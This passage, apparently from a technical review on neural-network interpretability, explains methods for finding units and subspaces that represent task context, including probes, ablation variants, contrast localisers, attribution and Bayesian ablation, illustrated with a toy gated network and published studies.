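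Such clusters do not always form. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function mattered most. Among the networks that learned every task, more than 80 per cent of those with ReLU or its smooth version, softplus, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with functions that level off at high inputs had only two, the minimum the algorithm allowed. The researchers could not explain this difference. All the successful networks with levelling-off functions were also gated recurrent networks, since none of the simpler ones learned all 20 tasks.

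Training order also affected how specialised the units were. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, with a penalty on changing weights important for earlier tasks, most units were involved about equally in the two rule-dependent tasks. The fractional task variances of neurons that Mante and colleagues had recorded in monkeys formed a similar single broad peak, but noise may account for part of that similarity. If noise added 0.5 to both of h1's variances, its fractional task variance would fall from 1 to (1.5 − 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The researchers reduced the noise by merging 36 stimulus conditions into four and averaging over trials, but any remaining noise would make specialised neurons look more mixed.

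Later work found specialised clusters in other networks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another cluster, which had high variance when the network had to respond in the opposite direction, barely changed activity in the ordinary versions of the tasks. In *Decoding the Enigma*, Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers on ten working-memory tasks and identified clusters specialised for different kinds of memory. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applied fractional task variance to 20 networks and then silenced clusters in one of them. It recorded how often the network completed a trial separately from how often its completed trials were correct, which is useful because a network that stops responding has not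 necessarily lost the rule for a particular task.

### Sparse probes

A sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most k units, can show which units identify the task together, which scores for single units cannot. With k = 1, the best accuracy in the example network is 75 per cent, and any of the four gated units achieves it. With k = 2, the pair h1 and h2 identifies the task every time, as does the pair h3 and h4. The other four pairs of gated units stay at 75 per cent. For example, a probe using h1 and h3 cannot identify the task for the blue circle, because both units are silent under either cue.

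All four gated units score equally well on their own, so ranking the units and taking the top two would give a perfect pair only one time in three. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem for small k with an algorithm guaranteed to find the best combination. For larger k, they trained a probe on many units, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer units each time. To save computation, both methods started from the units with the largest mean differences. This first step would remove a unit like r+, so neither method is suited to finding units that are sensitive to the cue only through the interaction.

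A sparse probe also leaves out redundant units. If the hidden layer contained a unit that copied the cue, a probe with k = 1 would select that unit and omit h1 to h4, which do the gating. Gurnee and colleagues note this weakness and suggest removing the selected units and searching again.

They evaluated each probe by its precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, and its recall, the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

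F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unit h1 detects the colour cue with a precision of 1, because it is never active under the shape cue. Its recall is 0.5, because it is inactive for blue stimuli, so its F1 is 0.67. High precision with low recall suggests that a unit represents something narrower than the label, in this case "red, when colour is the task". Low precision with high recall suggests that a unit represents something broader or has several unrelated roles.

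### Context neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features described a whole passage, such as whether it was in French or in the programming language Go. The language affects which word should come next, so it is a task context, and the model has to infer it because no instruction specifies it.

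The researchers averaged each unit's activation over a passage and trained probes to identify the passage's language or source. Single units, mostly in the middle layers, detected these very well. But French and English passages contain different words, so this test confounded context with stimulus. The researchers then came closer to a crossed design by comparing the same token in different contexts. For example, many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one unit in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go code.

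To test whether the models relied on these units, Gurnee and colleagues set one unit's activation to zero throughout each passage and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. In the smallest model, which has 12,000 units, removing the French unit raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent and barely changed it on other languages. In the largest, which has 524,000 units, removing one French unit raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many units. The larger model may spread the same job over more units, but removing one unit at a time cannot show whether it does.

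The labels are only approximate. The French unit was also active on French names in English text, and many of the code units were inactive on code comments. Gurnee and colleagues thought these units were dedicated to one context, but stressed that this is hard to prove, because a unit might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

Their other experiments illustrate this danger. They looked for units that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many units in the early layers passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text the same units responded to many unrelated phrases. Another unit identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples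 to lower the score.

### Errors in selecting units

A search through thousands of units will, by chance, find some that seem to respond to the cue. Of 10,000 units that don't respond to the cue, about 500 will pass a test at the 0.05 level. Dividing the level by the number of tests gives a threshold of 0.000005, which makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many weak effects.

A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected units. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

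p ≤ q × rank / number of units

where q is the acceptable rate, then selects all units up to that rank. If q is 0.05 and 1,000 of the 10,000 units pass, the cut-off is 0.005. About 9,000 insensitive units would then contribute about 45 false positives. Srivastava and Eckstein corrected for the false discovery rate when they tested how a cue changed the responses of individual units.

Correcting the p-values does not correct the inflated scores of units chosen for scoring highly. Suppose again that none of 10,000 noisy units responds to the cue, and that the experimenter records 20 presentations under each cue. The highest scaled difference will typically exceed 1.2 by chance, not far below h1's 1.41, but the same unit's expected score on new data is zero. Units that do respond to the cue also have inflated scores if the experimenter selected them this way.

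The remedy is to choose the units on one part of the data and report their scores on another. An experimenter who also tunes k, the threshold or the layer needs a third part. The parts should contain different stimuli and wordings, for the reasons given for probes. Gurnee and colleagues tested their probes on held-out data, but compared model sizes using the highest held-out F1 over all layers. This slightly favours larger models, which have more layers and units to choose from. The advantage can hardly explain the clearest context neurons, but it could matter for small differences between models.

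Thresholds can also mislead, because they can separate units with nearly identical scores. In the 20-task networks, the researchers assigned a unit to the first task's group if that task accounted for more than 90 per cent of the unit's summed variance over the two tasks. With the half-strength cue described earlier (w = 0.5), h1 has an activation of 1.5 for red stimuli under the colour cue and 0.5 under the shape cue, and its activation for blue stimuli is 0. Its variances are therefore 0.5625 and 0.0625, and the colour task's share is exactly 90 per cent. This leaves the unit out of the group, but a slightly stronger cue would put it in. The full distribution of scores shows whether the threshold falls in a natural gap or cuts through a continuous range.

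Units can't be matched across training runs by their number. Exchanging h1 and h3 together with all their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so unit 1 preferring the colour task in one run is no evidence of what unit 1 will prefer in the next. The distribution of scores can still be reproducible. For the 20-task networks, the distribution of fractional task variance in a single network closely matched the average over 20 networks.

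Scores also depend on treating each unit as a separate axis. If h1 and h3 are replaced with two new units, (h1 + h3)/√2 and (h1 − h3)/√2, a linear probe can read exactly as much from the new pair, but their fractional task variances are both 0 instead of 1 and −1. As a control, the researchers who studied the 20-task networks rotated the whole layer's activity at random, recomputed the scores, and obtained clearly different distributions. The specialisation was therefore a property of the units themselves and not of any arbitrary set of directions. Networks without specialised units need the methods described later for combinations of units.

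### Comparing layers by their number of sensitive units

The layer with the most sensitive units may not be where the network represents the cue, as an image network trained to detect a tilted line shows. The line could appear on the left or right, and a box marked one side. When the line was present, it was inside the box 80 per cent of the time. The box is a cue to location rather than to the task, which is always to decide whether the line is there, but the same methods apply.

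In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein analysed 1.8 million units from convolutional neural networks. Early layers had separate units for the cue and the target, while later layers had units that responded to both. In a commentary on this work, *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, Chapman and Denison (2025) add that tuned units were rare in earlier layers and most common in the first dense layer, where every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer.

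The rarity is partly due to how little of the image each early unit covers. The early layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies a few small filters, called kernels, at every position in the image, with one unit per kernel and position. In the closely related network of Srivastava and Eckstein, the kernels cover three by three positions, and each convolutional layer ends by merging blocks of two by two. With the usual step sizes, a unit receives input from a patch 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 8 in the second and 18 in the third. Most first-layer units therefore never receive input from the cue or the target, whatever the network has learned. Units tuned to both appeared in the third layer, but only for one location at a time, and the dense layer combined the two locations.

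Layer size also affects the count. The ten networks in the larger study had about 180,000 units each. If their dense layer had 2,000 units, like the one in the related network, it held only about 1 per cent of the total. If 2 per cent of the convolutional units and 90 per cent of the dense units were sensitive to the cue, the convolutional layers would have about 3,560 sensitive units and the dense layer 1,800. The convolutional layers would have the higher count despite their much lower percentage. Convolutional units with the same kernel also have the same weights, so they are not independent findings. It would be fairer to count kernels, or to include only units whose patch of the image contains the cue.

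Comparing cue sensitivity across layers can be meaningless if the network's wiring keeps the cue from reaching some of them. *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) describes a network cued by phrases such as "Focus on the bottom". Separate layers processed the text and the image, and their outputs were first combined in the first of three classifier layers. The image layers therefore could not respond to the cue, and between 95.5 and 98.5 per cent of their units were tuned to neither cue nor target. In the last text layer, 37.8 per cent of units were selective for a single location. Yet the cue's average effect on how well a unit detected the target was greatest in the last classifier layer, at 0.081, compared with 0.046 in the first. A single ranking of layers would hide the difference between encoding the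 cue, which many units in the last text layer do, and changing how the target is processed in response to it, which happens in the classifier layers.

The number of images determines how small an effect can pass the test. With 1,000 images per condition, an AUROC of about 0.525 is significantly different from 0.5, but with 10 images it has to reach about 0.76. Sampling noise also raises the average of |AUROC − 0.5| for units that don't respond to the cue, to about 0.01 with 1,000 images and 0.11 with 10. Srivastava and Eckstein used sets of 1,000 images and found average cue sensitivities of 0.05 to 0.08, well above the 0.01 expected from noise. Layers are comparable only if the number of images is the same and the threshold includes a minimum effect size as well as a p-value.

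An untrained network provides a further baseline. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports that every layer of a network trained only to recognise objects contained units selective for the emotional content of pictures, with stronger selectivity in the deeper layers. The same network with random weights showed no such effect, so the rise with depth came from training.

Even a fair count of sensitive units can fall from one layer to the next while the layer keeps the information. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024), single units carried less information about a target's direction in the last convolutional layer than in the fourth, but a decoder that used the whole layer remained accurate. The network had apparently moved from specialised units to a code spread over many units. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of the opposite change in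 language models, where early layers combined many units that each had several roles, and dedicated context neurons appeared mainly in the middle layers. A count of sensitive units should therefore appear next to the accuracy of a probe on the same layer. If the count falls but the accuracy does not, the information has changed in format rather than amount.

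## Testing by ablation whether the network uses those units

A unit can respond strongly to the cue without affecting the output. If the example network had a unit that copied the cue but had no outgoing connections, that unit would rank first on most of the scores above, but ablating it would show that the network performs just as well without it.

### The procedure and its controls

1. Choose the units on one set of stimuli, using any of the scores above.
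2. On new stimuli, measure the intact network's accuracy separately for every task.
3. Remove the chosen units and measure every task again.
4. Do the same with control sets containing the same number of units.

In the example network, silencing h1 and h2 leaves y at 0 for every stimulus under the colour cue, so the network gives no response. All four answers under the shape cue stay correct. Silencing h3 and h4 instead removes the responses under the shape cue and leaves the answers under the colour cue correct, which completes a double dissociation. Silencing h5 changes nothing.

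Removing any large group of units may harm a network, so ablation tests need control sets. Removing the same number of random units shows how much damage to expect. Removing units with scores near zero shows whether the score predicts damage at all. Of the three controls, only removing units chosen for a different task shows whether the damage is specific to the task. For example, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing key neurons from the language model Llama-3 changed the part of speech in 46.3 per cent of cases for verbs, against 4.5 per cent for random neurons. The random control shows that the key neurons matter, but only a test on other word classes could show that they matter for verbs in particular.

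The result also depends on how the experimenter draws the random set. A random pair from all five hidden units of the example network contains h1 or h2 in seven cases out of ten, and silencing a random pair makes the network lose 40 per cent of its correct answers on the colour task on average. If the pair is drawn only from units outside the chosen set, silencing it does not reduce accuracy on the colour task. In a large model, where the chosen set may be 1 per cent of all units, the overlap hardly matters.

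Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied most of these controls to five language models and six tasks. They chose units on 1,000 examples per task, measured accuracy on 200 others, and drew random controls from outside the chosen set. Their measure of damage is

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

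If an intact model scores 80 per cent, and its accuracy falls to 70 per cent without the control set and to 30 per cent without the chosen set, the difference between the two ablations is 40 points. Dividing this by the intact score of 80 gives a necessity of 0.5. A necessity near zero means that the chosen units matter no more than the control units.

### Zero, the mean, or the value under the other cue

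Ablation removes a unit's contribution by replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the value the unit has on a matched input, such as the same stimulus under the other cue. The table shows how many of the four answers in each task stay correct in the example network, counting y = 0 as no response.

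| Intervention | Colour task | Shape task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| h5 set to zero | 4 | 4 |
| h1 set to zero | 2 | 4 |
| h1 set to its mean (0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| h1 and h2 set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| h1 and h2 set to their means | 0 | 4 |
| h1 and h2 set to their values under the other cue | 0 | 2 |
| h1 to h4 set to their values under the other cue | 2 | 2 |

Zero ablation tests whether the network can work without everything the unit supplies, including any constant part. Suppose the network had two more units that were always at 3, one added to y and the other subtracted from it, so that they cancelled. Neither would carry any information, but silencing the first would lower y by 3, and the network would answer "right" every time.

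Mean ablation tests whether the network depends on a unit varying across inputs, so it has no effect on the two constant units. It can also miss a useful unit. Fixing h1 at 0.5 lowers y from 2 to 0.5 for a red stimulus under the colour cue, but the answer is still correct. Reporting y as well as accuracy would reveal this drop.

Counterfactual ablation tests whether the task signal in these units determines what the network does. When h1 to h4 all take their values from the other cue, the network answers "right" for the red circle under the colour cue, which is the answer to the shape task. It performs the wrong task perfectly, but its accuracy in each task is 50%, the same as guessing, so an experimenter should record which answers change. The last two rows also show that inactive units can be part of the mechanism. The shape task depends on h1 and h2 staying inactive, and the network gets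 the red circle and the blue triangle wrong in that task when these units take their values from the colour cue.

The counterfactual value still depends on the stimulus, so it can preserve useful information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classifies counterfactual ablation as partial for this reason. It classifies zero, mean and resample ablation as total. Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on a randomly chosen input.

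No replacement value is neutral in practice. In an appendix, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared zero and mean ablation in image networks and found that zero ablation did significantly less damage. One likely reason is that many units usually output 0. Unit h1, for instance, is at 0 in six of the eight conditions and never at its mean of 0.5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) ablated attention heads in reasoning models and found that mean ablation hardly distinguished two groups of heads, since ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper used zero ablation instead, but treats the results only as evidence of what happens when heads are completely removed.

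Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on one 32-billion-parameter model in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose 0.1 per cent of the neurons for each task and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks. In each cell below, the first number is the average loss in percentage points on tasks from the same domain, and the second is the loss on tasks from other domains.

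| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the amount of damage varied up to eightfold. Counterfactual ablation did the most because it removes evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for a wrong one. The amount of damage is therefore not comparable between studies that used different replacement values.

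### Are selective units important?

In 2018, researchers disagreed over whether a unit's selectivity says anything about its importance. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* measured how selectively units in image networks responded to one class of image:

selectivity = (mean for the preferred class − mean for the others) / (mean for the preferred class + mean for the others)

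Highly selective units turned out to be no more important to overall accuracy than other units. This suggested that studying them could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the finding but also measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal affected overall accuracy and the more it affected the worst-hit class.

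The two results are compatible, but Zhou and colleagues' measure suits task context better, because a network with 20 tasks could lose one completely while its average accuracy fell by only 5 points. Selecting the class or task with the largest accuracy drop overstates that drop, just as selecting the highest-scoring units overstates their scores, so the reported drop should be measured on separate data.

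### Units chosen by a contrast between conditions

Neuroscientists locate specialised brain regions with a contrast localiser, which compares activity in a condition that requires some ability with activity in a similar condition that does not. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They presented 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, recorded the output of every layer, and ranked the units by a t-value, which is the difference between each unit's mean outputs for sentences and non-words divided by the standard error of that difference.

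Ablating the top units severely impaired language in all ten models tested. Removing the top 0.125 per cent of units caused a large drop in scores on three sets of language tests (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). With the top 1 per cent removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfool", but it completed the sentence normally when random units were removed instead.

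This shows that the units are important, but it is weaker evidence that they are specific to language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model that cannot process sentences cannot perform any task given in words. The same method gave mixed results for other abilities. Units chosen for demanding reasoning mattered more than random ones in only three of ten models, and units chosen for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want, did so in four of ten.

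Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two abilities on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their theory-of-mind localiser compared unit activity on ten stories about a person's false belief and ten about an outdated photograph. Their mathematical localiser compared activity on 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 and 100 using numbers between 1 and 20. They averaged each unit's activity over each prompt's tokens and ranked the units by t-value.

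They then set 1 per cent of the units to zero, choosing either the top-ranked units, the bottom-ranked units or a random set, which they redrew 15 times for each model. They tested theory of mind with three collections of questions about false beliefs, and the other ability with three collections of mathematical and visual problems, two of which they gave only to the vision-language models. All the questions were multiple choice, and the models had to generate the letter of the answer.

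Removing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a text-only set of 4,914 problems, removing the bottom units lowered performance significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three collections of theory-of-mind questions, removing the mathematical units lowered performance more than removing the units chosen for theory of mind.

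The results are strong evidence against trusting this localiser without a lesion test, but they don't show that the models lack specialised units. With only ten stories per condition, noise alone would give the top 1 per cent of units t-values above about 2.55. The stories also differ in both their wording and the reasoning they require, so the design does not cross task with stimulus.

The bottom units are also a questionable control. Jamaa and colleagues define them as the units with the lowest t-values, which are strongly negative, so these units respond to the contrast in the opposite direction. In the example network, a contrast between the colour cue and the shape cue would put h3 and h4 at the bottom, and removing them would destroy the network's ability to do the shape task. Likewise, a unit most active on easy sums may well be important for mathematics, which could explain the result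 on MATH.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They wrote four sets of localiser stimuli with the help of a language model, with 100 items per condition, and used the units with t-values closest to zero as controls. They tested 20 models on questions about theory of mind and about pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

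Removing the chosen units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale. This was only 0.06 more than the loss from removing control units (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.11), so removing the control units did about three quarters as much damage. The results for pragmatics were similar. Only three of the eight ways of choosing units led to clearly or marginally more damage than the controls. Larger stimulus sets and a better control therefore revealed an effect, but it was small and depended on the choice of stimuli. Removing the chosen units also tended to impair the models' ability to keep track of objects, so these units may serve something more general than social reasoning.

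### Units chosen by their effect on the answer

A contrast localiser considers only how a unit's activity changes. Han and colleagues also took into account how much the output depends on the unit. They used pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

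The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the unit's activation. The product estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation without a separate run for every unit.

In the example network, with y as the output, changing a red triangle to a blue one under the colour cue lowers unit h1 from 2 to 0. Unit h1 has a gradient of 1, so its attribution is 2. Unit h2 rises from 0 to 2 and has a gradient of −1, so its attribution is also 2. Unit h5 also falls from 2 to 0, but it has no connection to the output, so its gradient and attribution are both 0. A contrast between red and blue stimuli would have given h5 a positive score.

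Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Removing the neurons chosen for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but not the kinds of reasoning from one another. This makes it less likely that the groups merely reflect differences in vocabulary.

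Han and colleagues' results contrast sharply with Jamaa and colleagues', but the studies differ in more than how they chose units. Han and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of matched pairs per task, and they ablated neurons inside the layers rather than units in the layers' outputs. They also removed fewer units. In the 32-billion-parameter model, removing 0.05 per cent of neurons did 12.9 times as much damage within a domain as outside it, but the ratio fell to 4.7 at 1 per cent and 2.6 at 5 per cent. Testing several ablation sizes would show whether a negative result comes from removing too many units.

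This kind of attribution finds units that help compute the answer, but those units don't necessarily encode the task. Both problems in a pair belong to the same task, so a unit that encodes only the task cue has the same activation on both and scores zero, even if the network depends on it. To find such units, each pair would have to contain the same stimulus under two cues that require different answers.

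Li and Subramani found that ablation was more task-specific when they removed individual neurons than when they removed whole attention heads and blocks of neurons. With whole heads and blocks, removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than removing another task's set, depending on the attribution method. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Most of the heads and blocks that the tasks shared were blocks of neurons that every task seems to need.

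Li and Subramani chose the top 10 per cent of neurons for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. These shared neurons were important for the task, but they typically made up only about 4 per cent of the set for any one example. The sets chosen by the two attribution methods for the same task also overlapped by only 16 per cent. A successful ablation therefore shows that a set of neurons matters, but another method might find a largely different set that matters too.

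### Redundant units and compensation

Ablation can also miss units that the network uses. Suppose the example network had two copies of h1, each with half the original weight. Silencing one copy would lower y for red stimuli under the colour cue from 2 to 1, and every answer would still be correct. Only silencing both would cause errors, so testing one unit at a time would miss both copies.

Zhou and colleagues removed units in groups, building each group by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 per cent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random groups of units made almost no difference.

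Compensation is harder to detect, because the unit that takes over may be inactive until the damage occurs. Suppose the example network had a later unit, b, that also received the original inputs and was added to y:

b = ReLU(c + gC − gS − h1)

In the intact network, h1 cancels the input that would activate b, so b is always 0 and no sensitivity score would reveal it. If the experimenter silences h1, b takes on exactly the values that h1 had, and y does not change. Later layers in a language model could compensate in this way because the residual stream carries information from earlier layers to them.

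The experimenter can separate the two effects by silencing h1 while holding b at its normal value of 0. Then y falls to 0 for red stimuli under the colour cue, which shows that the intact network relies on h1. A small loss after ordinary ablation is evidence only that the network can work without h1.

### A probability distribution over ablations

Testing combinations of units reveals redundancy, but it produces far more results than a researcher can read individually. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) turns these results into a probability distribution over masks. A mask is a list with a 1 for every unit that is kept and a 0 for every unit set to zero. Ordinary ablation measures the probability of success at a task given a mask. Nam and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each mask given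 success.

They treat all masks as equally likely beforehand and weight each one by its odds of success:

weight = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

A mask with 95 per cent accuracy has a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, while one with 50 per cent has a weight of 1. Each mask's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If accuracy were used as the weight, the better mask would be only about twice as likely as the worse one.

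For each unit, let p be the total probability of the masks that keep it. The unit's importance is one minus the entropy of p:

importance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Importance is 0 when p is 0.5, meaning successful masks keep and remove the unit equally often. It is 1 when they always keep it or always remove it. A unit that interferes with a task can therefore score as high as one the task needs, and only p distinguishes them.

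Suppose accuracy is 95 per cent when the first of two units is present and 50 per cent when it is absent, whether or not the second is present. The four masks then have weights of 19, 19, 1 and 1, which total 40. For the first unit, p is 38/40 = 0.95 and importance is 0.71. For the second, p is 20/40 = 0.5 and importance is 0. The table adds two cases in which the units depend on each other.

| Relation between the units | Accuracy with both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Importance of first, second |
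|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First needed, second irrelevant | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0.71, 0 |
| Either one is enough | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Each cancels the other | 95% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 0, 0 |

In the second row, removing one unit at a time would show no damage, so 0.07 is an improvement, but it is a low score for a pair the network needs. The third row resembles the two constant units described earlier. Silencing one unit does great damage and silencing the other as well repairs it, yet both have an importance of zero.

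Nam and colleagues detect such cases with a second measure, which compares the entropy of the whole distribution with the sum of the individual units' entropies. The two are equal if the units are independent. Otherwise the whole distribution's entropy is smaller, by 9 per cent in the second row of the table and by 36 per cent in the third.

They applied the method to a network that receives an animal's name and a class of features, such as "category", and has to produce the animal's features in that class. Each of the 36 classes is a task. A layer of 24 units represents the task and influences how the network processes the animal.

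Across ten trained copies of the network, importance correlated with activation at 0.661, but many highly active units had low importance. Part of the correlation follows from the method, because setting a unit to zero changes little if it is already near zero. The low importance of many active units is more informative, because it means that how strongly a unit activates during a task is an unreliable guide to whether the task depends on it.

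The entropy of the whole distribution was only 4.62 per cent below the sum of the individual units' entropies, so there was little of the redundancy or cancellation shown in the table. Even so, knowing that a successful mask kept a particular unit reduced the uncertainty about which of the 36 tasks the mask belonged to by only about 4 per cent. Knowing the whole mask reduced it by 82.6 per cent, because the mask combined many weak clues from separate units.

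The method takes a lot of computation. With 24 units there are about 16.8 million masks, and the full calculation for 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to sample likely masks with about 1 per cent of that computation. Its distribution was close to the true one but measurably different, and training it becomes harder as the number of units grows.

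They also tested the method only on a layer built to hold the task. This layer receives only the task input, so its units cannot carry information about the animal. In an ordinary hidden layer, removing a unit might lower accuracy because the network has lost information about the stimulus rather than the task. Comparing a unit's importance across tasks would help, since a unit that every task needs may well carry the stimulus. But the comparison would not be conclusive, because unit h1 matters for only one task and carries both the cue and the colour.

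## When the task is carried by combinations of units

Silencing units, one at a time or in sets, can separate two tasks only if the tasks rely on different units. But the network may represent a task as a direction in the layer's activity to which every unit contributes a little. No unit then looks specialised, and silencing units cannot impair one task while sparing the other.

### Rotating the example network

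Suppose the example network passes h1 to h4 through one more layer before the response. The four new units have no ReLU, so they can be negative:

u1 = (h1 + h2 + h3 + h4) / 2
u2 = (h1 − h2 + h3 − h4) / 2
u3 = (h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) / 2
u4 = (h1 − h2 − h3 + h4) / 2

The signs come from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. With the factor of one half, the formulas amount to a rotation, which preserves the distances and angles between activity patterns. Applying the same formulas to u1 to u4 gives back h1 to h4, so the response layer can undo the rotation. Its output, y = h1 − h2 + h3 − h4, equals 2u2, so all eight responses are unchanged.

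| Cue | Relevant feature | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | left |
| Colour | Blue | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | right |
| Shape | Triangle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | left |
| Shape | Circle | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | right |

No unit is now specific to one task. Units u2 and u4 vary equally in both tasks, so their fractional task variance is 0. Units u1 and u3 do not vary within either task, so the measure is undefined for them. Ablation also finds no task-specific unit. The table shows how many of the four answers in each task stay correct after ablation.

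| Set to zero | Colour task | Shape task |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 4 | 4 |
| u2 | 0 | 0 |
| u3 | 4 | 4 |
| u4 | 4 | 4 |
| The plane of the original h1 and h2 | 0 | 4 |
| The plane of the original h3 and h4 | 4 | 0 |

Silencing several units together does not help. Any set that includes u2 destroys both tasks, and any other set destroys neither.

Unit u3 is 1 under the colour cue and −1 under the shape cue, so the cue can be decoded from it perfectly, and any search for units that encode the cue would rank it first. But silencing u3 or reversing its sign changes no response, so the network does not use it. The cue affects responses one layer earlier, by gating h1 to h4, and u3 only reflects that gating.

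The last two rows of the table show what the unit-by-unit search misses. Removing the plane of h1 and h2 means converting the activity back into h1–h4, setting h1 and h2 to zero, and converting it forward again. For a red stimulus under the colour cue, the activity (1, 1, 1, 1) lies entirely in that plane, so nothing remains. For a triangle under the shape cue, the activity (1, 1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to the plane, so it does not change. The double dissociation from the unrotated network is still present, but in directions that are combinations of units.

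This dissociation shows that the activity for the two tasks lies in separate planes, but not that the next layer processes the tasks separately. Here it does not, because both tasks reach the response through u2. Removing the plane replaces u2 with (u2 − u4)/2, and the intact network never uses u4, so the ablation works partly by mixing an unused signal into a used one.

### Searching for subspaces

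In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, learn it from the activity. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else. They then restrict the matrix in three ways, each less strict than the one before:

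- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- An orthogonal matrix may also rotate the activity.
- An invertible matrix may be any reversible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

The rotated example fails the first test but passes the second. The third is needed when the directions for the two tasks are not perpendicular. Suppose task A uses the direction (1, 0) and task B uses (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out task A's direction leaves (0, 0.6) of task B's activity, a loss of 40 per cent of its length. A general linear map can give each direction its own coordinate, so that setting task A's coordinate to zero leaves task B's activity intact. However, this map has to distort the space, stretching some directions three times as much as others.

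For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained the matrix together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the correct output for task A from block A alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from block B. They then ran the original network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step they converted its activity to the new coordinates, set one block to zero and converted it back. Their double-dissociation index summarises the result:

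index = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops, or 0 if this is negative

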